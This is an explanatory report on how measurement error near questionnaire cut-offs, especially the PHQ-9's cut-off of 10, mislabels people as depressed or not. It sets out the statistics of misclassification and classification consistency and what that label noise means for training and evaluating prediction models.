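# Misclassification near diagnostic cut-offs and its effect on prediction models

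## Symptom scales, cut-offs and what counts as the wrong category

A symptom scale is a questionnaire that scores a person's symptoms. Clinics use such scales to find patients who may need treatment, and researchers use them to estimate how common a condition is or to train statistical models that predict who has it. Many of these uses require a yes or a no, so the user picks a cut-off, and anyone who scores at or above it counts as positive. Every score contains some error, and near the cut-off even a small error can turn a no into a yes. Developers who train a model on these classifications therefore train it partly on wrong ones, and if they test it against more classifications of the same kind, they judge some of its predictions against wrong answers.

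Most of the evidence on this problem concerns depression, and above all one questionnaire, the nine-item Patient Health Questionnaire or PHQ-9.

### The PHQ-9 and its cut-off of 10

The PHQ-9 lists nine symptoms, including low mood, loss of interest, poor sleep, tiredness and thoughts of death or self-harm. Patients rate how often each has bothered them over the past two weeks as not at all (0), several days (1), more than half the days (2) or nearly every day (3), so the total runs from 0 to 27. In *The PHQ-9*, Kroenke, Spitzer and Williams (2001) tested the scale on 6,000 patients in primary care and obstetrics-gynaecology clinics and set the lower limits of mild, moderate, moderately severe and severe depression at 5, 10, 15 and 20. Their stated reasons were that clinicians can easily remember these cut-offs and that other cut-offs made no noticeable difference to how the severity bands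 related to patients' functioning.

A second way to score the same form is to count symptoms instead of adding points. The nine symptoms are the criteria for major depression in the DSM, the diagnostic manual of the American Psychiatric Association. Major depression requires at least five symptoms on more than half the days, one of them low mood or loss of interest, and thoughts of death or self-harm count if they occur at all. The clinician is then expected to rule out physical causes, normal bereavement and a history of mania. The two methods can give different results. A patient who marks "several days" for eight symptoms and "more than half the days" for the other scores 10 with at most two symptoms that qualify. Another who marks "more than half the days" for low mood and three other symptoms, and "several days" for thoughts of self-harm, meets the five-symptom count with a score of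 9.

Researchers choose a cut-off for the total score by giving the same people the questionnaire and a diagnostic interview. In the 2001 study, a mental health professional who did not know the scores interviewed 580 of the patients by telephone within 48 hours and diagnosed major depression in 41. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition who score at or above the cut-off. At a cut-off of 10, it was 88% (36 of 41). Specificity is the share of people without the condition who score below the cut-off, and it was also 88% (472 of 539). Raising the cut-off lowers sensitivity and increases specificity. At 9 they were 95% and 84%, and at 15 they were 68% and 95%.

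Researchers usually balance sensitivity against specificity by choosing the cut-off with the highest Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. Among the cut-offs from 9 to 15 that Kroenke and colleagues examined in detail, the index is highest at 9 (0.79, against 0.76 at 10), so 10 seems to have become the customary cut-off partly because it is a round number. It has still held up fairly well. In *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024) reported that pooled data on 44,503 people from 100 studies confirmed 10 as the best cut-off when the comparison was a semi-structured interview. Against fully structured interviews, which follow a fixed script, the best cut-off was 8.

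A single small study is a poor guide to where the cut-off should be. Levis and colleagues drew 1,000 artificial studies of 100 people each from the pooled data, and the "optimal" cut-off ranged from 2 to 21. With 1,000 people in each study, it still ranged from 5 to 11. The real studies had a median of 194 participants, 28 of them depressed. *The validity and reliability of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 for screening depression*, for example, reported that the Youden index was highest at 9 in primary care in Botswana. But the index was 0.487 at 9 and 0.482 at 10, a difference far too small to show that Botswana needs its own cut-off.

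The Youden index also gives sensitivity and specificity equal weight, but a clinic with a long waiting list may prefer a higher cut-off, and a service trying not to miss anyone may prefer a lower one.

### From cut-off to label

Researchers can use a cut-off to turn scores into training labels, the yes-or-no outcomes that a model is trained to predict. For example, they might assign 1 to everyone who scores 10 or above and 0 to everyone else. Replacing a graded score with two categories is called dichotomisation, and it is easy to overlook in a published paper. *Investigating the Impact of the Number of Medication Use on Depression*, an analysis of national health survey data, treats a PHQ-9 score of 10 or more as the presence of depression. In *Measuring Mental Health Variables in Computational Research*, Shani and Stade (2025) observe that computational studies of mental health tend to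 use such categories, and warn that people close to the boundary may be put in the wrong one.

Dichotomising at 10 separates people who score 9 from people who score 10, but groups the latter with people who score 27. The resulting label also omits the clinical evaluation that is meant to follow a positive screen. In the 2001 interviews, 103 patients scored 10 or more, of whom 36 had major depression, 34 had a milder depressive disorder and 33 had no depressive disorder. Sensitivity and specificity were both 88%, but major depression was rare in the sample (7%), so false positives outnumbered true positives. If a model predicted these labels perfectly, only about a third of the patients it flagged would have major depression.

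Researchers commonly summarise a finished model with two further measures, the AUC and calibration. The AUC is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. It can also be calculated for a questionnaire. Kroenke and colleagues found an AUC of 0.95 for the PHQ-9, which means that a randomly chosen patient with major depression scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it about 95 times in 100, counting a tie as half. Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model gives each of 200 patients a 30% chance of depression and 60 of them have it, the model is well calibrated at that level. Halving every probability would make the model poorly calibrated but would not change its AUC, because the patients would stay in the same order.

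Sensitivity, specificity, AUC and calibration all compare a prediction or a score with an answer that somebody has accepted as correct. A researcher cannot tell from any of them alone whether that answer was right.

### Observed scores and true scores

The standard account of error in questionnaires, classical test theory, splits an observed score *X* into two parts:

*X* = *T* + *E*

*T* is the true score, the average score a person would get if they could repeat the same questionnaire endlessly, with each repetition independent and their condition unchanged. *E* is the measurement error, the score on one occasion minus the true score. If a man's true score is 8 and he scores 11 today, his measurement error today is +3. The standard error of measurement is the typical size of this error in scale points. *Monitoring depression treatment outcomes with the patient health questionnaire-9* (2004)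 estimates it at roughly 2.5 points for the PHQ-9.

Reliability is the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from variance in true scores, or var(*T*) / var(*X*). If the observed scores in a clinic have a variance of 25 and the true scores a variance of 20, the reliability is 0.8. Reliability depends on the group of people as well as the questionnaire. The same questionnaire is less reliable among people with similar true scores, because the errors are as large as before but the true scores vary less.

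The term "true score" is slightly misleading. A woman who always plays down her symptoms on paper has a low true score, because averaging any number of her answers would not remove the effect of that habit. The true score also changes when the condition does. Shani and Stade cite long-term studies in which people moved above and below diagnostic thresholds from week to week, and some of that movement will have been depression lifting or returning. A different answer the following week therefore need not involve any error.

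### Three meanings of "misclassified"

Writers on this subject use "misclassified" for at least three different things:

1. **Wrong side of the true score.** The observed score is on one side of the cut-off and the true score is on the other, as with the man above who scores 11 with a true score of 8.
2. **Mismatch with the interview.** The questionnaire gives one answer and a reference interview, meaning a structured or semi-structured diagnostic interview against which researchers check the questionnaire, gives another.
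3. **Mismatch with a real condition.** The diagnosis itself, however carefully somebody made it, does not correspond to a condition that the person has.

Researchers cannot observe true scores, so they use a scale's reliability to estimate how many people score on the wrong side of the cut-off. They can directly count disagreements between the scale and the interview. Among the 580 patients in the 2001 sample, 67 scored 10 or more without having major depression and 5 had major depression but scored lower, for a total of 72 disagreements. Kroenke and colleagues called scores of 10 to 14 a "gray zone". Of the 48 interviewed patients in that zone, 8 had major depression, 17 had another depressive disorder and 23 had no depressive disorder.

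However, the count depends on which reference interview is used. Levis, Benedetti and colleagues (2018), in *Diagnostic accuracy of the PHQ-9 depression screening tool*, describe a semi-structured interview as something like a guided conversation, in which a clinician can add questions and use judgement about whether a symptom is present. In a fully structured interview, a lay interviewer reads the questions word for word and does not probe. Fully structured interviews may be more reliable but less valid, because two interviewers would agree more often even when both were wrong. The same patient, with the same score, can therefore be classified in agreement with one reference interview but not with another.

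The same patient can be correctly classified in one sense and misclassified in another. Ruth, a hypothetical patient, scores 10, but her true score is 8.7. Two bad nights just before the appointment affected her memory of the fortnight and raised a couple of her answers by a step, which put her on the wrong side of the cut-off. The next day a clinician interviews her and learns from follow-up questions that she has five symptoms on most days, including low mood, and that she habitually understates them on forms. The clinician diagnoses major depression. Because the questionnaire and interview agree, a validation study would count Ruth as correctly classified. Some weeks later a blood test shows an underactive thyroid gland, and her symptoms clear up with thyroid treatment, so the diagnosis of depression did not match the condition she had.

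If Ruth's blood test had been normal and her depression real, her diagnosis would have been correct, but her score would still have been on the opposite side of the cut-off from her true score. A more precise questionnaire would not have helped her, because without the random error she would have scored below 10 and the questionnaire would have missed a case that the interviewer found. The random error happened to cancel out her tendency to understate her symptoms. A study that reports a reduction in one kind of misclassification may therefore not have reduced the others.

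### Is there a real category to match?

The idea of a real condition is less simple for depression than for Ruth's thyroid. For most people with depressive symptoms, no blood test can settle whether they are depressed. It is also disputed whether depression is a separate state that a diagnosis can get right or wrong, or whether symptoms form a continuum, like height, and "depressed" means beyond a certain point on it.

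Taxometric analysis is a family of statistical methods for testing whether a condition is a distinct category or a point on a continuous dimension. The researcher measures how several indicators of the condition vary together across people, then compares the pattern with two sets of simulated data, one generated from two distinct groups and one from a smooth dimension. *Dimensions over categories* (Haslam, McGrath and colleagues, 2020) pooled 317 taxometric findings from 183 articles. Findings that favoured a dimension outnumbered those that favoured a category by five to one, and mood disorders were among the consistently dimensional areas. Some studies had found a category for depression, but more had found none. Support for categories was much more common in the older literature. Of the findings that did not use the comparison with simulated data, 58% were categorical, against 17% of those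 that did.

In the 2001 PHQ-9 study, primary care patients in the lowest score band reported that symptoms had interfered with their usual activities on an average of 2.4 days in the past three months. The averages for the next four bands were 6.7, 11.4, 16.6 and 28.1 days. The average rises by about as much at the cut-off of 10 as it does at 5 and 15. The bands are at least five points wide and could hide a small jump, but nothing in these figures suggests that illness begins at 10. Patients who scored 5 to 9 were worse off than those who scored below 5, yet a yes-or-no label puts both in the same group.

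Haslam and colleagues listed a few conditions that, unlike depression, may plausibly be categories, including alcohol use disorder, problem gambling and autism. In *Categories or dimensions?*, Toffalini, Calderan and colleagues (2026) found that most studies of autism did report a category, but that many of them had recruited patients and non-patients separately and merged the two groups. When the reviewers simulated this procedure on purely dimensional data, it consistently produced false categories. Any training set built from clinic patients and healthy volunteers would have the same gap between the groups, because it would include few people with symptoms in between.

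The case for categories rests mainly on the need to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to prescribe an antidepressant or accept a referral. Toffalini and colleagues accept that diagnoses may remain useful for access to services, school accommodations and clinical decisions even where the underlying traits are continuous. Haslam and colleagues say that latent structure should not be the only basis for choosing between categorical and dimensional systems. Those planning the next edition of the DSM appear to agree. In the American Psychiatric Association's podcast *The Future of the DSM*, they expect that categorical diagnoses will probably stay, with more dimensional thinking alongside them.

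This is a good argument for making yes-or-no decisions but a weaker one for recording yes-or-no data. A clinician can decide from a graded score as easily as from a label, and can use a different cut-off for a referral than for a prescription. Fixing the label at 10 imposes one cut-off on every later user of the model.

If depression is a continuum, the question of whether a person who scores 10 "really" has it may have no answer beyond how severe the symptoms are. Some diagnostic mistakes are still possible, including the one involving Ruth's thyroid. The other two kinds of misclassification are also still possible, since neither requires a natural break. Similarly, a faulty speedometer can put a driver on the wrong side of a 50 km/h limit even though nothing in physics changes at that speed.

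## How measurement error produces wrong categories: the calculation

The number of people whose observed scores fall on the wrong side of a cut-off depends on how large the measurement errors are and how many people have true scores close enough to the cut-off for an error to move them across it. The standard error of measurement and a few assumptions are enough to calculate this number. The calculation covers only the first meaning of "misclassified", in which the observed and true scores are on opposite sides of the cut-off.

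### One person

Suppose that a questionnaire's errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of *s*, the standard error of measurement. A person whose true score is *d* points from the boundary lands on the wrong side only if the error points towards the boundary and is larger than *d*. The probability of that is

1 − Φ(*d*/*s*)

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below a point *z* standard deviations above the mean. For someone exactly on the boundary, *d* is 0 and the probability is one half. It falls quickly as *d* grows.

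PHQ-9 scores are whole numbers but the normal curve is continuous, so for a cut-off of 10 the calculation puts the boundary at 9.5, halfway between 9 and 10. The pooled results of Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal detectable change of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9*, imply that *s* is about 2.06 points. A person with a true score of 12 is 2.5 points, or 1.21 standard errors, above the boundary. About 11% of a normal distribution lies more than 1.21 standard deviations below its mean, so that person has an 11% chance of scoring 9 or less. The last column of the table repeats the calculation with the older estimate of *s*, 2.5 points.

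| True score | Distance from 9.5 | Chance of the wrong side, *s* = 2.06 | Chance of the wrong side, *s* = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 or 10 | 0.5 | 40% | 42% |
| 8 or 11 | 1.5 | 23% | 27% |
| 7 or 12 | 2.5 | 11% | 16% |
| 6 or 13 | 3.5 | 4% | 8% |
| 5 or 14 | 4.5 | 1% | 4% |

Ruth, the hypothetical patient with a true score of 8.7, had about a 35% chance of scoring 10 or more, so her result was not unusual. In this report, "boundary noise" means label error that is frequent close to the cut-off and rare far from it. A more precise questionnaire hardly reduces error right at the cut-off. Cutting *s* from 2.5 to 2.06 lowers the chance of error by two percentage points at a true score of 10, but halves it at 13.

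The same figures give the chance that a person's category would change on a second attempt. Someone with a true score of 10 has a 60% chance of a positive result and a 40% chance of a negative one. If this person completed the questionnaire twice, with independent errors, the chance of one positive and one negative result would be 2 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 48%. At a true score of 12, it would still be 20%.

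### A population with the cut-off at the median

The expected share of a population that is misclassified is the chance of error at each true score, multiplied by the share of people with that score and summed over all scores. Rudner (2001) did this calculation in *Computing the Expected Proportions of Misclassified Examinees* for a simulated 50-item exam with a pass mark near the 40th percentile. The exam classified 88.5% of examinees correctly. It failed 8.5% of those whose true ability was above the pass mark and passed 15.8% of those whose true ability was below it.

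Rudner's reported reliability of 0.92 for the exam looks like a mistake. True ability had a standard deviation of 1 and the standard error averaged 0.393, so the reliability was about 1/(1 + 0.393²), or 0.87. The exam is therefore a weaker example of a reliable test misclassifying people than it first appears.

Average error rates like these also don't show that the errors fall mostly on examinees near the pass mark. Rudner calculates that if examinees may sit the exam three times, the chance that a deserving one fails every time is 0.085 cubed, or 0.06%. This assumes that every deserving examinee has the same 8.5% chance of failing each time. But most have almost no chance of failing, while the few near the pass mark have a chance of nearly a half. With these differences included, about 1% would fail all three, more than ten times as many.

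If scores follow a normal distribution and the cut-off is at the median, a short formula replaces the adding up. On a chart with true scores on the horizontal axis and observed scores on the vertical axis, a line through the median of each makes four quadrants. The people in the wrong category are in the upper left, with a low true score and a high observed score, and in the lower right, with the reverse. According to MathWorld's *Bivariate Normal Distribution*, each of these two quadrants holds a share of arccos(*r*)/(2π), where *r* is the correlation between the two scores. The total share of people in the wrong category is therefore arccos(*r*)/π.

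That leaves the correlation. Errors are unrelated to true scores, so the covariance of observed and true scores is just var(*T*). Dividing it by the two standard deviations leaves the standard deviation of *T* over that of *X*, which is the square root of the reliability. Two administrations of the questionnaire also have only *T* in common, but both contain error, so the division is by var(*X*) and the correlation is the reliability itself. Hence:

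share on the wrong side = arccos(√reliability) / π

share whose two results disagree = arccos(reliability) / π

The arccosine turns a correlation into an angle, and dividing that angle by 180 degrees gives the proportion of people on the wrong side of the cut-off. A correlation of 1 gives 0 degrees, so nobody is on the wrong side, while a correlation of 0 gives 90 degrees, so half are. At a reliability of 0.85, the square root is 0.922 and the angle is 22.8 degrees, so 12.7% of people are on the wrong side. For two administrations, the angle is 31.8 degrees, so 17.7% of people would change category. Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, give general versions for other cut-offs that a computer can evaluate.

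| Reliability | On the wrong side of a median cut-off | Two administrations disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 18.5% | 25.3% |
| 0.80 | 14.8% | 20.5% |
| 0.85 | 12.7% | 17.7% |
| 0.90 | 10.2% | 14.4% |
| 0.95 | 7.2% | 10.1% |
| 0.99 | 3.2% | 4.5% |

### Why high reliability still leaves many wrong labels

If a test has a reliability of 0.85, measurement error accounts for 15% of the variance in its scores. Variance is in squared points, so the typical error in points is the square root of 0.15 times the standard deviation of the scores, or about 39% of it. The 39% figure is the relevant one for misclassification, because people are put in the wrong category when an error in points moves their score across the cut-off.

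Because of the square root, a developer has to cut the error variance to roughly a quarter to halve the share of people on the wrong side. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how reliability rises when a test gets longer. For a nine-item questionnaire with a reliability of 0.85, it predicts that adding nine questions of the same quality would raise reliability to 0.92. The share on the wrong side would then fall from 12.7% to 9.2%. Doubling the length again, to 36 questions, would reduce it to 6.6%. A developer can add fewer questions by choosing ones that are most informative close to the cut-off. When Rudner added ten such questions to the simulated exam, the share of examinees in the right category rose from 88.5% to 91.7%.

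Reliability also reflects easy distinctions, such as the one between people with no symptoms and people with severe ones, whereas a cut-off has to separate people with similar scores. Rogosa (1999), in *How Accurate Are the STAR National Percentile Rank Scores for Individual Students?*, calculated the effect of this on California's school tests. The fourth-grade reading test had a reliability of at least 0.94. Yet if one pupil truly belonged at the 40th percentile and another at the 50th, there was a 20% chance that the weaker reader would get the higher score. On the ninth-grade mathematics test, which had a reliability of about 0.9, the corresponding chance was 31%.

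### A cut-off in the upper tail

Few screening cut-offs are at the median. The cut-off for depression, for example, is well up in the tail, because most people in a general population have few symptoms. In that part of the scale, fewer people have each score than the score below it. Measurement error is as likely to move someone across the cut-off from one point below as from one point above, but there are more people just below, so more cross upwards than downwards and false positives outnumber false negatives.

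Suppose that scores are normally distributed with a reliability of 0.85 and that 10% of people score at or above the cut-off. The cut-off is then 1.28 standard deviations above the mean of the observed scores. True scores have the same mean, but their standard deviation is only 0.92 times as large, so the cut-off is 1.28/0.92, or 1.39, true-score standard deviations above the mean. Only 8.2% of people have true scores that high, so the observed prevalence is more than a fifth too high, even though the errors average zero.

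In a population of 10,000, the full calculation gives these numbers:

| | Observed score positive | Observed score negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True score positive | 645 | 177 | 822 |
| True score negative | 355 | 8,823 | 9,178 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

There are twice as many false positives as false negatives. Only 5.3% of the population is in the wrong category, compared with 12.7% with a median cut-off, so classification accuracy rises to 94.7%. But the positive labels are much worse for training a model, because more than a third of them are wrong, compared with about an eighth at the median. Overall accuracy is high despite this because nearly everyone is a clear negative, and labelling all 10,000 people negative would be right 91.8% of the time.

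### Skewed scores

Real PHQ-9 scores cluster at the low end instead of forming a bell curve. Tomitaka, Kawasaki and colleagues (2018), in *Distributional patterns of item responses and total scores on the PHQ-9*, examined the scores of 5,372 American adults from a national survey. Almost a third (31.9%) scored 0. Above the lowest scores, the number of people at each score followed an exponential curve that falls by about 19% per point, which gives about 123 people at 9 for every 100 at 10. A review, *Patterns of item score and total score distributions on depression rating scales*, reports similar right-skewed distributions for other self-rated scales in large general-population samples.

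The median formulas are of little direct use here because the median of such a population is far below 10. Adding normal error to an exponential distribution does not change its slope, except near the bottom of the scale, so the number of people at each true score around 10 should fall by the same 19% per point. With *s* at 2.06, about 21% of the people who score 10 or more would then have true scores below the boundary, and about 14% of those with true scores above it would score 9 or less. False positives still outnumber false negatives, but by a smaller ratio of about 1.7 to 1, and an observed prevalence of 10% corresponds to about 9.1% by true score. The errors have less effect than in the normal example because an exponential curve has a longer tail, so a larger share of the positives are well above the cut-off.

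One rule does not depend on the overall shape at all:

share on the wrong side ≈ 0.8 × *s* × share of people per point at the boundary

The rule is exact if the number of people at each true score rises or falls in a straight line around the boundary, and a good approximation if the line curves gently. If 3% of a population have true scores between 9 and 10, and *s* is 2.06, about 5% of the population are placed on the wrong side of the boundary. The rule also explains why a sample made up of clinic patients and healthy volunteers has few errors of this kind, since few people in it are near the boundary. That gap also makes the sample unlike most populations in which people would use the model.

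Studies of educational tests also suggest that the general approach works when scores are not normally distributed. Lee and Harris describe the normal method as quite robust when its assumption fails. Livingston and Lewis (1993), in *Estimating the Consistency and Accuracy of Classifications Based on Composite Scores*, replaced the bell curve with a more flexible family of distributions that can be lopsided. Their estimates of the percentages classified correctly and consistently were mostly within one percentage point of the actual values.

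### Whole numbers

Lee (2008), in *Classification Consistency and Accuracy for Complex Assessments Using Item Response Theory*, handles whole-number scores without assuming that errors follow a normal curve. The method calculates the probability of every possible total for a person at a given level, then adds up the probabilities of the totals on the wrong side of the cut-off.

The choice of boundary for true scores does matter, because these scores need not be whole numbers. The calculations so far use 9.5, which puts a woman with a true score of 9.8 above the cut-off. If a cut-off of 10 is taken literally, she is below it and has a 56% chance of being misclassified. Lee and Harris note that analysts usually use the same cut-off for true and observed scores, though the theory does not require it. In the exponential example, moving the true boundary from 9.5 to 10 would lower the number of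 true positives by another tenth. This half-point convention therefore affects the estimated prevalence about as much as measurement error does.

### Errors that vary along the scale

The weakest of the three assumptions is that errors are the same size for everyone. A person whose true score is 0 must score 0 every time, so there is no error at the bottom of the scale, and the same reasoning applies at the top. Lee and Harris explain that in the simplest model of right-or-wrong test items, error is largest in the middle of the scale and shrinks toward both ends.

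This matters for the PHQ-9 because most people score near the bottom. An average over the whole population includes many people with very small errors, so it probably understates the error at 10. Livingston and Lewis offer a rough correction that treats a questionnaire as a set of equally difficult yes-or-no items. With the mean, standard deviation and reliability that Wang and colleagues pooled, the PHQ-9 is equivalent to about 23 such items. The standard error would then be about 1.5 points at a true score of 2 and 2.7 points at a true score of 10. Lee and Harris call the method somewhat ad hoc, and the exact figures should not be relied on heavily. Still, the 2.5-point column in the first table is probably closer to the real error around the cut-off than the 2.06-point column. If so, someone with a true score of 12 would have at least a 16% chance of being misclassified, rather than 11%.

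The asymmetry can reverse when measurement error varies with the true score. The pass mark in Rudner's simulated exam was below the average ability, so slightly more examinees were just above it than just below, and equal errors would have produced more false negatives than false positives. Instead, 6.5% of all examinees were false positives and 5.0% were false negatives, probably because guessing made the weaker examinees' scores less precise. A reversal seems unlikely for the PHQ-9. If the error grows with the true score as the 23-item model implies, and the number of people falls by 19% with each additional point, false positives still outnumber false negatives by about 1.7 to 1.

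Another weakness of the 2.06 estimate is that Wang and colleagues derived it from Cronbach's alpha, which measures reliability by how closely the answers to different questions agree on a single occasion. Lee and Harris point out that alpha leaves out error that comes from the occasion itself, so it is likely to make a test look more reliable than it is. Ruth's two bad nights raised several of her answers together. Alpha counts such a shared rise as a real difference between patients, so part of the error that pushed her over the cut-off would have counted as true score.

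## Computational studies of how well scales classify

Apart from one rough correction, the calculation so far assumes that measurement error is the same size for everyone. Researchers who have people's answers to each question can improve on this by using the pattern of answers to estimate how precise a scale is at different levels of severity. They can then estimate how accurately and consistently the scale classifies people at any cut-off, without asking anyone to complete the questionnaire twice.

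### Estimation from a single administration

The usual tool is item response theory, a family of models that relate each answer to an unobserved trait, such as the severity of someone's depression. The trait, θ, normally has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in the population. For questions with ordered answers, a common choice is the graded response model:

P(answer *k* or higher) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(θ − *b*ₖ)))

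The threshold *b*ₖ is the level of θ at which a person has a 50% chance of choosing answer *k* or a higher one. The discrimination *a* describes how steeply that chance rises with θ. Researchers estimate both from a sample's answers.

Lee sets out the remaining arithmetic in general form. Suppose a questionnaire has three yes-or-no questions and a cut-off of 2, and people at a certain level of θ have a 50%, 60% and 30% chance of answering yes to each. If their answers are otherwise independent, the chance of three noes is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.7, or 14%. The same method applied to the other seven patterns gives a 41% chance of a total of 1, a 36% chance of 2 and a 9% chance of 3, so the chance of a positive result is 45%. The true score is the sum of the three chances, 1.4. This is below the cut-off, so a negative result is correct and classification accuracy at this level is 55%. Classification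 consistency is the chance of two positives plus the chance of two negatives, 0.45² + 0.55², or 50.5%.

The PHQ-9 has 262,144 possible answer patterns, so programs compute the distribution of total scores by adding one question at a time instead of listing every pattern. They repeat the calculation at many levels of θ and average the results, weighting each level by its share of the population.

Gonzalez's *Evaluating screening measures and implications for health equity* describes a simpler version based on the linear factor model. Under this model, the expected total score rises linearly with the trait, and the errors around it are normally distributed with the same variance at every trait level. The calculation is the same as the normal-error one, except that the error variance comes from the fitted model.

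These methods come from educational testing, where the cut-off is a pass mark. According to Lee, the first ones, in the 1970s, mainly handled right-or-wrong questions. Livingston and Lewis then developed a more flexible method that works for any kind of score and needs only one set of scores and their reliability. Young and Yoon (1998) applied it to American school examinations in mathematics and English in *Estimating the consistency and accuracy of classifications in a standards-referenced assessment*. Depending on the grade and subject, the examinations classified 85% to 98% of students accurately, and 77% to 96% consistently, as having met the standard or not.

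Rudner's simulated exam, which had 88.5% accuracy, was an early use of item response theory for the same purpose. *Expected Classification Accuracy* (Rudner, 2005) extended the method to questions with several score levels and tried it on a ten-question reading test from Maryland that sorted pupils into five bands. The expected accuracy was 81.4%. The testing agency recognised that individual scores were not accurate enough, so it reported only group results. Halving the standard errors would raise accuracy to 91%, and halving them again would raise it to 95%. The share of pupils in the wrong band falls roughly in proportion to the standard error, which matches the rule of thumb for a single cut-off.

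Rudner's method assumes that errors are normally distributed. Guo (2006), in *Expected Classification Accuracy using the Latent Distribution*, dropped that assumption and compared the two approaches on a 32-question state test with three bands. The estimated accuracy was 85.8% with Rudner's method and 87.0% without the assumption, so the shape of the error distribution seems to matter little for a fairly reliable test. Guo left open whether this also holds for short or imprecise tests.

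### How many people can a short scale classify reliably?

As with Rudner's exam, an average does not show how much the risk of error differs between people. In *On the consistency of individual classification using short scales*, Emons, Sijtsma and Meijer (2007) therefore counted the people whom a scale would put in the right category nearly every time.

Emons and colleagues first chose a certainty level, usually 90%. A person meets this level if at least 90% of endless independent repetitions of the questionnaire would classify them correctly. People close to the cut-off don't meet it, and the range of trait levels they occupy is the unreliability interval. To find its lower end, Emons and colleagues started at the cut-off and moved down the trait until 90% of the possible totals fell on the correct side. They found the upper end by moving up. The scale reliably classifies the share of each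 group that lies outside the interval. Emons and colleagues call this share "classification consistency", though that term usually means the chance of getting the same result twice.

They computed the results exactly for hypothetical questionnaires, assuming a normally distributed trait. The questionnaires had 6, 8, 10, 12, 20 or 40 questions, with either yes-or-no answers or five ordered ones. The cut-off put the top 50%, 25%, 10% or 5% of people in the group needing treatment. The questions had low or high discrimination, chosen so that a six-question test would have a Cronbach's alpha of about 0.60 or 0.80. In the main analysis, every question was centred on the cut-off, where it is most useful.

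The table gives results for five-answer questions at the 90% certainty level. Each cell shows the percentage of people truly above the cut-off whom the questionnaire would classify reliably, first with low and then with high discrimination.

| Number of questions | Top 50% | Top 25% | Top 10% | Top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 52–67% | 38–55% | 27–45% | 22–39% |
| 8 | 58–72% | 44–60% | 33–51% | 28–45% |
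| 12 | 65–77% | 52–67% | 42–58% | 36–53% |
| 20 | 73–82% | 62–74% | 52–66% | 47–62% |
| 40 | 81–87% | 72–81% | 64–75% | 59–71% |

Twelve good questions classify 77% of a group consistently when the cut-off is at the median, so the claim in the paper's abstract that short tests classify at most 50% consistently is too strong. It is closer to the truth for cut-offs in the upper tail, where most screening cut-offs are. Tests with 20 or 40 questions do much better, although even 40 good questions leave a quarter of the top 10% without a reliable result.

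People above a high cut-off are classified less reliably because most of them are only just above it. With six yes-or-no questions of low discrimination, the unreliability interval extends 0.74 standard deviations above the cut-off, wherever the cut-off is. If the cut-off separates the top half of the population, 46% of the people above it are beyond this interval, compared with only 17% if it separates the top 5%. People below a high cut-off are classified more reliably because more of them are far from it. When the cut-off separates the top 10%, a six-question test with five answer options per question reliably classifies 82% to 90% of the people below it.

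The other features of the questionnaires mattered less. Offering five answers instead of two usually added only a few percentage points, and spreading the questions out along the trait made almost no difference when each question had five answers. Requiring less certainty helps, but even when a person only had to be classified correctly 80% of the time, short tests with weak yes-or-no questions and a high cut-off met that standard for no more than half of the people above the cut-off.

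A six-question test with an alpha of 0.80 would reach about 0.86 by the Spearman–Brown formula if it were as long as the PHQ-9, so the high-discrimination figures are more relevant to that scale. They suggest that if a tenth of a population is truly above the cut-off, a questionnaire like the PHQ-9 would reliably classify about half of those people. This may be optimistic because the hypothetical questions were all designed to be most precise at the cut-off. The normal-error calculation gives only about a third, assuming a reliability of 0.85 and equal errors across the scale.

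Emons and colleagues conclude that short tests should be used to make decisions only about people outside the unreliability interval, and that important decisions need at least 20 questions, and preferably 40, or several separate pieces of information. The first recommendation is hard to follow because the interval applies to true scores, and a clinician sees only the observed score. For example, a test with six low-discrimination questions, each with five possible answers, is scored from 0 to 24. With a cut-off of 12, the interval runs from about 8.5 to 15.5. A patient who scores 16 appears to be outside it but could easily have a true score of 14.

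### Why average accuracy looks so much better

The K6 measures psychological distress with six questions, each with five possible answers. The total runs from 0 to 24, and a common cut-off is 13. With item parameters from people aged 16 to 34 in an Australian national survey, the item response calculation gives an average accuracy of 0.93 and an average consistency of 0.90. The linear factor model gives almost identical averages. These averages are high even though the K6 has the same format as the six-question tests that Emons and colleagues found so unreliable.

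The two results do not conflict. An average over everyone mostly reflects people far from the cut-off, who are easy to classify. Someone with hardly any symptoms has almost no chance of scoring 13 or more on the K6, so each such person raises the average. Emons and colleagues report results separately for people above and below the cut-off, and they count a person as reliably classified only if the chance of the right result is at least 90%.

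One kind of figure can be roughly converted into the other. In the K6 calculation, the cut-off was about 0.97 standard deviations above the mean, so about 17% of people were truly above it. If errors are normal, an average accuracy of 0.93 then implies an unreliability interval from about 0.5 to 1.4 standard deviations above the mean. More than three-quarters of the whole population are outside that interval, but slightly less than half of the people truly above the cut-off are. For six good five-answer questions, Emons and colleagues found that the figure corresponding to this last one was 55% when the top quarter were above the cut-off and 45% when the top tenth were, so the K6 result fits theirs well.

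Average accuracy also doesn't show how many positive results are wrong, as in the earlier example of 10,000 people. In the simulated K6 data, 19% of people scored 13 or more. Since only 17% were truly above the cut-off and 7% were misclassified, about a quarter of the positive results must have been false. At a cut-off of 20, average accuracy rose to 0.98, but only about 3% of people scored that high, so classifying everyone as negative would have been about as accurate.

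Average accuracy also depends on the population. The K6 figures come from simulated people whose average distress was one standard deviation above the survey group's, because some item thresholds were otherwise too high to be useful. In a less distressed population, fewer people would be near the cut-off, so the same questionnaire would be more accurate on average.

A graph of consistency at each level of the trait avoids this problem. Gonzalez, Georgeson and colleagues, in *Estimating Classification Consistency of Screening Measures*, drew one for the CES-D, a 20-question depression scale with a usual cut-off of 16, using answers from 371 Canadian undergraduates. Average consistency was 0.86. The curve dips sharply around the cut-off, which is about half a standard deviation above the mean, and consistency is below 0.90 for anyone between 0.10 standard deviations below the mean and 0.95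 above it. If the trait is normally distributed, about 37% of people are in that range. A consistency of 0.90 requires about a 95% chance of being classified correctly each time.

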